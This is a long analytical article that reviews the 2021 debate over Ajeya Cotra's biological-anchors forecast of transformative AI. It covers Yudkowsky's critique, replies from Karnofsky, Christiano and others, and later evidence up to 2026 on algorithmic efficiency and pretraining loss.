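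Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy on 23 December in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. She had estimated when one route would become affordable, without claiming that AI would arrive by that route. Her estimate was still the largest influence on his own timeline, apart from his trust in other people's judgement. He had written in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful for setting limits on the date.

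In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasting, defended the focus on computation. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Shulman argued that it makes sense for anyone predicting AI from its inputs to put the most effort into the input that changes most, especially since better hardware also improves software by letting researchers run more experiments.

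Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who had worked with MIRI, objected that this confused labour with knowledge. Even if the number of researchers stayed constant, their discoveries would accumulate, so steady labour could still produce large changes in algorithms. Shulman replied that studies that tried to separate the two effects tended to find that both had contributed, but hardware more. If he was right, a forecast based mainly on hardware would capture most of past progress. It could still miss the date by a decade. If better algorithms halved the computation needed every year instead of every two and a half years, the simplified calculation would give about 2035 instead of 2046.

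### The failures of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky's other main argument was that people had made this kind of forecast before, each time believing they had fixed the last person's mistake.

Yudkowsky's first example was Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). From a study of the retina, Moravec estimated that the brain does about 10¹³ operations a second, and he projected that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010. They reached it in 2008, very close to his forecast, but no human-level AI followed. Cotra could say that Moravec had counted only the computation needed to run a mind and had forgotten the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky thought that was easy to say in hindsight. In 1988 programmers wrote chess programs and ran them, and few people imagined that AI would one day take millions of times more computation to train than to run.

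Several commenters thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. Christiano found what seemed to be the essay's source, a sentence in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain's computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do the same by 2030. Christiano read this as a prediction that AI would have large effects sometime between those dates, with broad error bars. Kokotajlo found that Moravec had also predicted in the book that personal computers would be human-equivalent in 40 years and that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50, or by 2038. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, added that Moravec later projected cheap human-level computing in the 2020s and thought research couldn't really begin without it. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have changed his argument between 1988 and the later work, after seeing ten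 more years go by.

The commenters read Moravec as predicting a date of about 2030, which nobody could have called wrong in 2021 and which now looks better than Cotra's. On that reading, Yudkowsky loses his best example of the method producing a wrong answer, though Moravec's reasoning could still be unsound.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is a weaker example. In 2001, he calculated that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and he extended the same curve smoothly to 2059. At a talk around 2004, Yudkowsky asked him how the curve could stay the same once machines as clever as people were designing the hardware. Kurzweil said their faster research was what would keep it on track. This is a real problem with Kurzweil's picture of the world after human-level AI, but Cotra's forecast avoids it by stopping when transformative AI arrives. Yudkowsky was also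 writing two years before 2023, so Kurzweil's date could not yet be checked.

His third example, from about 2006, bears more directly on Cotra. Someone on the internet had added up the computation done by all the brains in humans' evolutionary history, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky remembered thinking that the number was absurdly high. Rerunning evolution appeals to people because it requires no understanding of how to design a mind, but he thought researchers were bound to learn something that made it unnecessary. He couldn't have said what that would be, but it turned out to be gradient descent, which improves a network by repeatedly nudging each parameter in whatever direction reduces the network's errors.

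Yudkowsky thought that switching to gradient descent had already lowered the estimate of the computation required by about ten orders of magnitude, from evolution's total towards that of a single brain. He expected further discoveries to lower it more. So even if 10³⁴ FLOP was right for the methods of 2020, he thought the median should be lower, because the true requirement was more likely to fall below that figure than above it.

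Yudkowsky also noticed that Cotra's date was exactly thirty years away. The science fiction writer Charles Platt had observed that people always forecast strong AI about thirty years ahead. The novelist Vernor Vinge cited this "law" in a 1993 speech in which he also predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Thirty years is soon enough to interest people and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra had unintentionally chosen values for the uncertain inputs that gave a respectable answer.

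Platt's law is only a weak reason to suspect bias. Yudkowsky's own examples don't follow it very well: Moravec's date was 22 years away on Yudkowsky's reading and 40 to 50 on Kokotajlo's, and Kurzweil's was 22. Vinge also wrote in the same speech that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and Yudkowsky thought this more careful version might yet prove right. In the essay, the imaginary Open Philanthropy says that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. If that's true, it is a good answer, because a forecaster who followed Platt's law would have named an earlier year in 2000 than in 2020.

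### Could 2006 methods have matched 2021 results?

Cotra allowed for better algorithms by assuming that they halve the computation needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against the period from 2006 to 2021, which would contain five to seven and a half halvings, a 32-fold to 181-fold saving. He used a figure of about 50. If that were the whole contribution of better algorithms, 2006 methods should have been able to match anything AI did in 2021 with about 50 times the computation. By the same logic, they should have played Go as well as AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its computing power.

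In 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks more than a few layers deep, and adding computation to the older methods soon stopped helping. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. A winning entry in 2007 averaged the answers of 107 separate models. A modern engineer would wonder why the team hadn't trained one larger model, but in 2007 there was no standard way to get much better results from much more computation.

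Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how Open Philanthropy would respond, and left its reply blank. The alignment researcher Mark Xu supplied one in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that more computation improves an algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which it helps much less. A new algorithm may be only modestly better than an old one within the old one's range, but its main advantage is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. So better algorithms can appear to reduce the computation needed by a steady 30% or so a year while hardware grows, even though no amount of hardware would have made the 2006 methods work like GPT-3.

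Christiano had commissioned chess experiments that show both effects. They compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a much later program, Stockfish 8. A team could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's computation if it had modern software, or for far less than a thousandth of the cost if it had modern hardware. By that measure, hardware had improved more than software. But software mattered much more for reaching the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs couldn't make use of modern amounts of computation.

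Cotra's figure is of the first kind, since it describes how fast the computation needed for a fixed achievement falls. Yudkowsky's test is of the second kind. It shows when she could use her rate, but not that the rate was wrong. A forecaster in 2006 who asked how much computation the methods of the day would need to produce GPT-3 should have answered that those methods couldn't produce it at all, so no halving time would have given a date. Cotra's method works only if the algorithms of 2020 could produce transformative AI with some amount of computation that she could estimate.

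Kosoy argued that if every algorithm eventually stops improving, deep learning might stop too, before networks reach the size of a brain. Kokotajlo thought 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with the methods of 2020, and estimated that Cotra put the probability at about 50%. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't be enough. He expected the exact GPT design, scaled up with existing training techniques, to level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better".

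### Is 2050 an upper limit?

Defenders of the forecast could concede a lot and still argue that it gave a soft upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. Training a giant network is an expensive, brute-force way to get transformative AI. If it becomes affordable around 2050, and people spend the years before then looking for something cheaper, transformative AI should probably arrive by then. The forecast would be useful for this reason even if nobody ever trained the model Cotra described.

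Yudkowsky gave two replies, which were in tension. He doubted that the brute-force route would work at all, so he didn't think the date at which it became affordable limited when AGI could arrive. But he also said that Cotra's date was predictably too late, because researchers would find cheaper routes. In the essay, his imaginary opponents point out that 2050 is a sort of upper limit if it is predictably too late, but could just as well be too early if the method might fail outright.

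Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that" and restated his position as two claims. The first was that Cotra's calculation provided very little information about when AGI would arrive. The second was that her dates were too late, which he believed for reasons unrelated to biology. The claims are consistent, but separating them weakens the essay as an argument for early AGI. A reader who accepted every criticism of the anchors would have reason to ignore the 2050 estimate, but no reason to expect AGI in 2035 rather than 2070.

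What he recommended instead was to admit that any probabilities were intuitive, and to plan on getting no more than about two years' warning.

### How the forecast fared

Within two years, Cotra had moved her own dates forward. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. AI had advanced faster than she expected, and she had become more hopeful that training on short examples would be enough. The second change has a large effect in her model. In the simplified calculation, switching from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one cuts the training compute needed by a factor of 3,000, which brings the date forward by about 14 years. She had also somewhat lowered her bar for what counted as transformative, so the old and new medians aren't for quite the same event.

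Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thought Cotra had been right about most of what her critics disputed. AI had improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, progress had been fairly smooth, and her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Her weights for the anchors mattered little, because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. Using only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would give almost the same date.

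Cotra's largest error was in algorithms. Alexander drew on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with later measurements. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3. With hardware and spending included, Cotra expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to a 600-fold increase and a 140,000-fold increase. Algorithms account for a factor of 65 in this shortfall of about 230 times, and everything else accounts for a factor of 3.5.

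In a 2023 version of the model, Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox put the measured rates into that version and got 2030. The simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year and nothing else changes, the medium-horizon model becomes affordable in 2030 or 2031 instead of 2046, provided someone will spend $200 billion on it by then.

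Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers couldn't aim directly at transformative AI, as they had at image benchmarks. Alexander thought the study was misleading for this purpose because algorithms improve faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones. Even without Cotra's adjustment, the study's rate is a gain of only about 1.7 times a year.

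This was partly the error Yudkowsky had named. He had singled out knowledge of algorithms as what nobody could graph, and had mocked Cotra's halving time as a parameter loose enough to produce whatever date felt reasonable. He had also said that a fairly small change within deep learning would undo her calculation if it cut the computation needed by much more than half in two years. Tripling efficiency every year halves the computation needed about every eight months.

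But Yudkowsky had expected the method to fail because of paradigm shifts, changes in the basic way AI turns computation into ability, which no rate of improvement could capture. Alexander didn't think there had been one by early 2026. He judged the closest candidate, the move around 2024 to letting models use more computation while answering a question, too small to count. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning got there quickly or because researchers found something better. Alexander thought the first was happening, which made Yudkowsky "basically on the mark" about timing even though no new paradigm had appeared.

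This is probably a little generous to both of them. Putting measured growth rates into a model in 2025 shows that the model's structure was reasonable, but no forecaster had those rates in 2020, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that forecasters couldn't know them. Nobody yet knows whether the corrected date is right, either. Yudkowsky had expected the exact GPT design, scaled up with the training techniques of 2021, to level off not far beyond GPT-3, but Alexander found that the trends linking computation to performance had mostly held. Companies changed their training methods along the way, so nobody ran the exact experiment Yudkowsky described. Still, Cotra's assumption that the approach would keep improving with scale has held up better than his doubt about it.

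Cotra's stated uncertainty did less well. Her model gave only an 8% chance of AGI by 2030, a date close to the middle of people's forecasts by early 2026. Alexander agreed with Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that she had used a wide range for the computation needed but single fixed values for the halving times. If she had let the halving time for algorithms range from eight months to three years, her median might have moved only a little, but the chance of AGI by the early 2030s would have been much higher.

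### What others forecast

In Epoch AI's comparison, the median forecast in a 2022 survey of AI researchers was 2059, with a 12% chance by 2030. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 was a little earlier.

By early 2026, Alexander described the range under discussion as the late 2020s to the 2040s, and said later dates came mostly from people who expected deep learning to fail. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full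 automation was 2040.

These forecasts no longer follow Platt's law, which would now put AGI in about 2056. In 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to 2040, which brought her closer to Yudkowsky. Four years later, the cautious side gave 2040 as its median for full automation. That is a more demanding event than transformative AI in Cotra's sense, so Erdil's median for the latter may well be earlier than 2040.

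## Why did Yudkowsky and Soares expect AGI sooner than 2050?

Yudkowsky and Soares expected AGI before 2050 mainly because deep learning had progressed so far by 2021 even though researchers understood so little about intelligence. Yudkowsky also argued more generally that AGI would keep getting cheaper to build. He was probably right, but that doesn't show how fast the cost will fall, so someone could accept all his general arguments and still have a median estimate of 2050. He kept some of his more specific views to himself, partly to avoid helping anyone build AGI.

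### Knowledge and paradigm shifts

People seldom forget what they have learned about AI, so the cheapest known way to build AGI almost never gets more expensive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to shoppers, who buy whatever is cheapest and arrives soonest. He thought that over thirty years they were bound to find a better method than training a brain-sized network with gradient descent.

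Yudkowsky wrote that if AGI came as early as 2025, its builders might use methods that some researchers already knew. If it came around 2040, they would use methods that Open Philanthropy couldn't yet describe. Both dates are earlier than Cotra's median. He had much less to say about the possibility that deep learning would stall and its replacement would take until 2070. He was sure that better methods existed, but admitted knowing far less about how soon anyone would find them.

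The expected date of AGI depends heavily on how likely each big change in method is to be enough. If such changes arrive at random, once every fifteen years on average, and each has a 50% chance of being enough for AGI, the median date, counting from 2021, is about 2042. If the chance is one in three, the median is about 2052. In both cases, there is an 86% chance of at least one such change within thirty years. Two people could therefore agree that a paradigm shift is likely within thirty years and still have medians ten years apart.

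The argument applied just as well in 1988. Yudkowsky has his imaginary opponents point out that he could have told Moravec to expect AGI before 2010, since engineers would surely find a method that needed less computing power than copying the brain. He gives this objection some weight, but answers that although Moravec had probably overestimated the computing power a mind needs, correcting this wouldn't have helped predict the date, because nobody knew how long it would take to learn to build one. This answer also weakens his case against Cotra's date.

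Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, so growing knowledge is a reason for an earlier date only if that requirement falls faster. Kokotajlo, who also thought her median date was too late, argued that it would. He thought her rate was about right for ordinary refinements, but that researchers also have a really important idea about once a decade, which raises the average rate. His faster rate turned out to be closer to the truth than hers, though most of the later gains came from many improvements within deep learning.

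Yudkowsky's one concrete example of a method that needs less computing power was the mixture of experts, a network made of many smaller parts, only a few of which process each input. He didn't expect it to lead anywhere, and said that he wouldn't have mentioned it if he had. It has since become a standard design for leading models, including DeepSeek's. This supports his general claim that researchers would find methods that need less computing power, but it doesn't show that he could tell which ones would work.

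### The inefficiency of brains

Yudkowsky was also confident that a mind as capable as a human's could run on fewer operations per second than a brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person does in an instant, such as recognising a face, can take no more than about a hundred steps in a row. The brain makes up for this by having billions of neurons work at once. A chip can do billions of steps in a row, and a fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn. The reverse isn't always possible, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Transistors are also more exact than synapses, which are noisy.

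He added that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes fuel for cells, is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. By contrast, he estimated that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for the computation it does. This is reasonable evidence that evolution leaves things unoptimised, but a brain could waste nearly all its energy and still need every operation it performs.

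A more efficient design would bring AGI much closer if engineers already had it. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much computation per second as a brain. If it needed only as much as a brain, it would also have about a tenth as many parameters and need fewer training examples, so training it would take about 1/63 as much computation. In the simplified calculation for her medium-horizon anchor, that moves the date from 2046 to about 2038. If it needed a tenth as much as a brain, the date would be about 2031. But Yudkowsky had only argued that such designs are possible, and nobody in 2021 knew how to build one, so they could as easily be found in 2060 as in 2030.

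### From evolution towards a single brain

To people who insisted on using biology, and only to them, Yudkowsky argued that the computation needed for AGI had fallen by ten orders of magnitude, from the total used by evolution towards that used by a single brain. He put the starting point in 1960, when rerunning evolution might have been the only known way to get AGI from an unlimited computer.

He called this "nothing but a clever argument" for people who would otherwise make the same mistake and get a worse answer. When he thought about how far progress could go, he imagined a future textbook explaining how to build AI on a 1995 home computer.

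Taken literally, the argument hardly changes Cotra's forecast. A fall of ten orders of magnitude between 1960 and 2020 is a halving every 1.8 years, only slightly faster than she assumed, and gives about 2041 in the simplified calculation. Yudkowsky advised against this kind of extrapolation because some researchers might already know of methods that needed less compute and that outsiders hadn't heard of. Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's model already did what Yudkowsky was recommending. Its estimates ranged from the compute used in a single human lifetime to the compute used by evolution, and better algorithms moved probability towards the lower end. Kokotajlo was right about that, so their real disagreement was about how fast this shift would happen.

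### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and GPT-3

Recent AI systems gave Yudkowsky a more direct reason to expect AGI early. In a past debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that AI designs could generalise without much hand-tuning for each field. AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 then did better than he had expected. He wrote that he had been arguing only for the minimum such systems could do, and that his surprise suggested he had half forgotten this.

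AGI needs both computing power and knowledge of how to use it. If computing power can replace more of that knowledge than people thought, researchers have less left to discover, and AGI could arrive sooner. Yudkowsky thought that training ever larger networks had already removed the need for much of that knowledge.

How much AlphaGo should change anyone's forecast depends on what they had expected. In conversations with Yudkowsky on 20 and 21 September 2021, Christiano said AlphaGo shouldn't have been a great surprise. He measured progress in stones, the head starts that strong Go players give weaker ones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and in 2012 the best played at a strong amateur level. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from more hardware,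 so it was roughly on trend or slightly early.

AlphaZero was about eight stones stronger again. Christiano first guessed that it was five or six years ahead of schedule, then redid the estimate using Elo, a rating scale for players of games like chess and Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it represented sixteen years of progress in about five. Some of the gain came from hardware, and ratings based on a program playing against itself tend to exaggerate improvement. Christiano's final guess was that AlphaZero was about ten years early.

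Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen in hindsight to measure progress in stones because that made it look smooth. He still saw going from good amateur to top professional in four years as a huge jump. Christiano answered that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was using "stone" only to mean a fixed difference in Elo. He thought DeepMind could get so far ahead because hardly anyone had invested in Go before. Far more money was going into deep learning, so he expected fewer surprises of that size.

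Christiano's figures are good evidence against the view that Go programs suddenly became strong without warning. They are less relevant to the surprise Yudkowsky described in the essay, which was about generality. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi with one method, and no graph of Go strength can show how unusual that was. But nobody had graphed how much hand-design AI needed, so Yudkowsky couldn't show that this generality had arrived ahead of schedule. Even if AGI research as a whole were running as far ahead of Cotra's forecast as AlphaZero was of the Go trend, her median would move only to 2040.

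GPT-3 was harder to compare with a trend. Yudkowsky asked Christiano how he would measure the progress from GPT-2, and whether any measure would capture the change in quality that many people felt. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had spent about a hundred times more on GPT-3 than on GPT-2. Neither thought GPT-3 was very useful yet. Yudkowsky compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is still almost worthless commercially. He was impressed by how general GPT-3 was for such a simple design, and wasn't extrapolating from its usefulness.

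### Soares's reasons

Soares gave his reasons in his 2021 comments on Carlsmith's report. Fifteen years earlier, he wrote, people who thought AGI was far away could list things AI couldn't do, such as recognising ordinary objects in pictures, playing Go or StarCraft well, or using common sense to work out what a pronoun referred to. By 2021 AI could do nearly all of these things, and people found it hard to say exactly what was still missing. They could name really good programming or theorem proving, but Soares thought an AI that could do those would be very close to AGI.

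He also thought that AI in 2021 resembled other technologies shortly before they worked, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor. In his view, experts can point to specific obstacles when a technology is very far away. He admitted that this couldn't show that AGI was imminent, because the world might look much the same whether a technology is close or only fairly close.

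Soares had also tried to adjust his expectations until AI progress was slower than he expected as often as it was faster, and he ended up expecting rapid progress. He thought Cotra's model was conservative because AGI might need less computation than a brain and new ideas could matter a lot over fifty years.

Soares's strongest point is that the old list of obstacles had run out so quickly. But people could still name important ones in 2021. Cotra had noted in her report that AI needed far more experience than people do to learn a new skill, and GPT-3 couldn't work reliably on a task that took days. Both obstacles are harder to test than skill at Go, which may be why Soares thought the remaining obstacles were intangible. By 2026, OpenAI's models were solving mathematical problems that researchers had thought about for years. This partly tests Soares's view of theorem proving, which implies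 that AGI should be very near.

### What Yudkowsky withheld

Yudkowsky partly conceded that he couldn't call Cotra's forecast uninformative and also use it to show that AGI would come sooner. He then wrote that he thought her dates were too late "from my own model". His case for an early date therefore depended on that model, and he published only part of it.

The published part is his three quantities, his confidence that better methods existed and his impression of recent systems. He also moved his dates slightly later, because events had usually taken longer than he first guessed. He said Cotra's report hadn't influenced him at all and that he had never tried to make himself name a median year. In the September conversation, he described thirty years to AGI as a relatively long timeline.

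He was much less open about which methods might lead to AGI. He wouldn't mention promising ones, since doing so could bring AGI closer. This was reasonable if he had good ideas, but it meant readers saw only examples he thought were poor. They couldn't tell whether he had strong private evidence for an early date or just a strong intuition.

Yudkowsky thought that anyone with real inside knowledge of AGI's timing should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. He had made few such predictions himself, but one passage in the essay comes close to being one.

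### Did GPT level off?

Yudkowsky had guessed that the exact GPT design would level off at about GPT-4. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, so he meant the next model as he imagined it.

The guess shows that Yudkowsky's early dates for AGI didn't rest on scaling alone. He expected someone to find a better method, perhaps only a modest improvement within deep learning. Someone who expected AGI from a bigger GPT could have argued that Cotra overestimated how big the model had to be.

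The best evidence about levelling off comes from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

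In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published this figure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The models therefore typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

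The figures seem to support Yudkowsky. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from what it did after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. But a LessWrong user, gw (2026), wrote in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. If so, a much larger model might still have done better.

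Then the loss began to fall quickly. Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR, analysed OpenAI's figures with colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate but takes six months at the new one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says the company's loss has also kept falling.

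OpenAI measured the loss on a fairly small set of its own code. Mowshowitz reported a concern that the shape of the curve might be partly an artefact, but he doubted it. If the figures are roughly right, large networks trained to predict text did not level off near GPT-4. This result doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky, since OpenAI had changed its methods by 2026.

### Larger models or better methods?

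OpenAI's figures can't show how much of the recent improvement came from scale, because they don't include the computation used to train each model. In gw's explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and then used the additional computing power it had built up.

Over the longer run, better methods have clearly saved a great deal of computation. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading model that anyone can download, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic's model took about half as much computation as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of change when he argued that any given ability would require less and less computation.

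Much of the saving may come from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public data and model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. But small experiments probably understate the contribution of better designs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some innovations help much more in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but a large one four times as efficient.

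Scale still mattered, especially in earlier years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that algorithms had improved faster than hardware, but that growth in computation had contributed even more to performance than better algorithms had. Bigger budgets had paid for much of that growth.

Since 2024, training after pretraining has also made a large difference, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best scores on Epoch's capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly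 when reasoning models appeared. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that scores among open models with the same pretraining loss still rose about half as fast as scores at the frontier.

The best models now take surprisingly little computation to train compared with Cotra's anchors. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Cotra's medium-horizon anchor was 300 million times larger, though it assumed 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. That is slightly above her lifetime anchor and more than a hundred times below her short-horizon one. These models haven't made the economy grow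 ten times faster, so they aren't transformative in her sense. But if models only a little larger turn out to be transformative, Yudkowsky will have been right that the requirement was moving towards the amount of computation a single brain does.

His guess that GPT would level off had made an early date harder to justify, because researchers would first have to find something better. If he had expected networks like GPT to keep improving, the rest of his reasoning would have pointed to even earlier dates. To the extent that his guess was wrong, that is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

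When OpenAI published its figures, Yudkowsky commented that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the graph. This fits his view that nobody can use a smooth trend to predict when AGI will arrive. Even if he or any other forecaster had known in 2021 exactly how the loss would fall, they would still have had to guess what a model could do at a loss of 0.76.

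## What did the 2021 debates with Christiano and Cotra settle about timing?

The debates settled very little about timing. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued mainly about takeoff. They mentioned dates only in passing, and none of them seems to have given a median date for AGI. The disagreement that mattered most for timing was over whether anyone can use trends in hardware, software and spending to estimate how close AGI is.

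### The people and the chats

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and on 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky objected to it section by section in an online chat. Christiano joined that evening, and the two continued over the following days. Cotra took part from 21 September and often restated one man's view so that the other could see where they differed. Shulman, Ngo and Bensinger commented in later sessions, and Shulman and Yudkowsky also talked separately.

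Cotra and Karnofsky both worked at Open Philanthropy, but Karnofsky didn't take part in these conversations. Christiano had been one of OpenAI's leading alignment researchers. He founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2021, according to *Paul Christiano*, an entry in an index of Astral Codex Ten posts. MIRI published the conversations between November 2021 and February 2022. It included *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* in the same series, just before Karnofsky's reply.

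### Remarks about dates

While arguing that AI was already starting to help the economy, Cotra added in brackets that Yudkowsky's timelines obviously left little time for growth to accelerate. Later that day, during an argument about Moravec, Christiano suggested that 2030 should still look like a reasonable forecast to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky did not dispute either remark. His silence is only weak confirmation, since he was arguing about something else each time and his opponents could be wrong about him. Cotra also attributed to him a more than two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, because she had misread the odds of his bet with Caplan.

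Yudkowsky gave his most informative answer on the first evening, when Christiano asked whether he would be surprised if, ten years later, AI was a pretty big deal but there was still no AGI. He answered, "Mildly but not too surprising". If a mildly surprising outcome is one he had given a 30% or 40% chance, he thought AGI was more likely than not by 2031. But the question covered two things, and Yudkowsky may have found the lack of AGI less surprising than AI becoming so important without it. In that case, a median of 2035 would fit his answer just as well.

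Yudkowsky also took very early dates seriously. In a comment on the published chats, he wrote that the final slide towards AGI could start in 2022 and be over by 2024, and that a start in 2022 wouldn't surprise him. He said he was expressing ignorance, to contradict people who were sure it couldn't happen so soon. He also felt that AI had progressed faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would be less surprised than Christiano by a lull, because Yudkowsky expected progress to depend on insights that nobody could schedule. These remarks suggest that he spread his probability over a wide range of dates, with a good deal of it in the 2020s.

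Christiano expected that in the near future, bigger networks trained with known methods would improve steadily at reasoning, including theorem proving, and at automating research. But he thought they wouldn't reach human level at these things within five years, and that people would have "crappy versions of all of them". He gave about a 10% chance that such a system would by then be clearly on track to improve itself without human help, however slowly.

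In mathematics, this was too cautious. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, was proved using AI in November 2026, almost exactly five years later. The result doesn't strictly refute Christiano, because he had been talking about scaling without clever additions and companies did more than that. It is still a reason to think that his way of extending trends gave dates that were too late, at least for mathematics.

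### Trends or thresholds?

Cotra summed up Christiano's method, and he broadly accepted her summary. He looked at how much hardware and software had improved for a given amount of effort, estimated how fast the effort would grow, and projected the trend forward. He thought this worked better in larger fields, because a small team can leap ahead where hardly anyone has been trying, but each discovery is a smaller part of total progress when thousands of people are looking for improvements.

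Shulman argued from the law of large numbers that progress is steadier when it comes from more discoveries. If a year's progress comes from about four independent discoveries of equal size, chance alone will typically make it vary by half from year to year, compared with about 5% if it comes from 400. Christiano thought AI was becoming more like the case with many discoveries, as semiconductors and solar panels had. He expected companies to be investing trillions of dollars a year before AI took over its own development.

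Yudkowsky thought important inventions often come from unpopular approaches within large fields. Many people were investing in transport before the Wright brothers flew, but very few were working on the right kind of flying machine. A LessWrong commenter made a related objection that Christiano's predictions depend on how broadly one defines a field. Startups regularly beat large companies, even though an industry of investors is looking for the next one to do so. Christiano's trends should give some warning of AGI if it comes from mainstream work on large networks, but they might give none if it comes from a neglected method.

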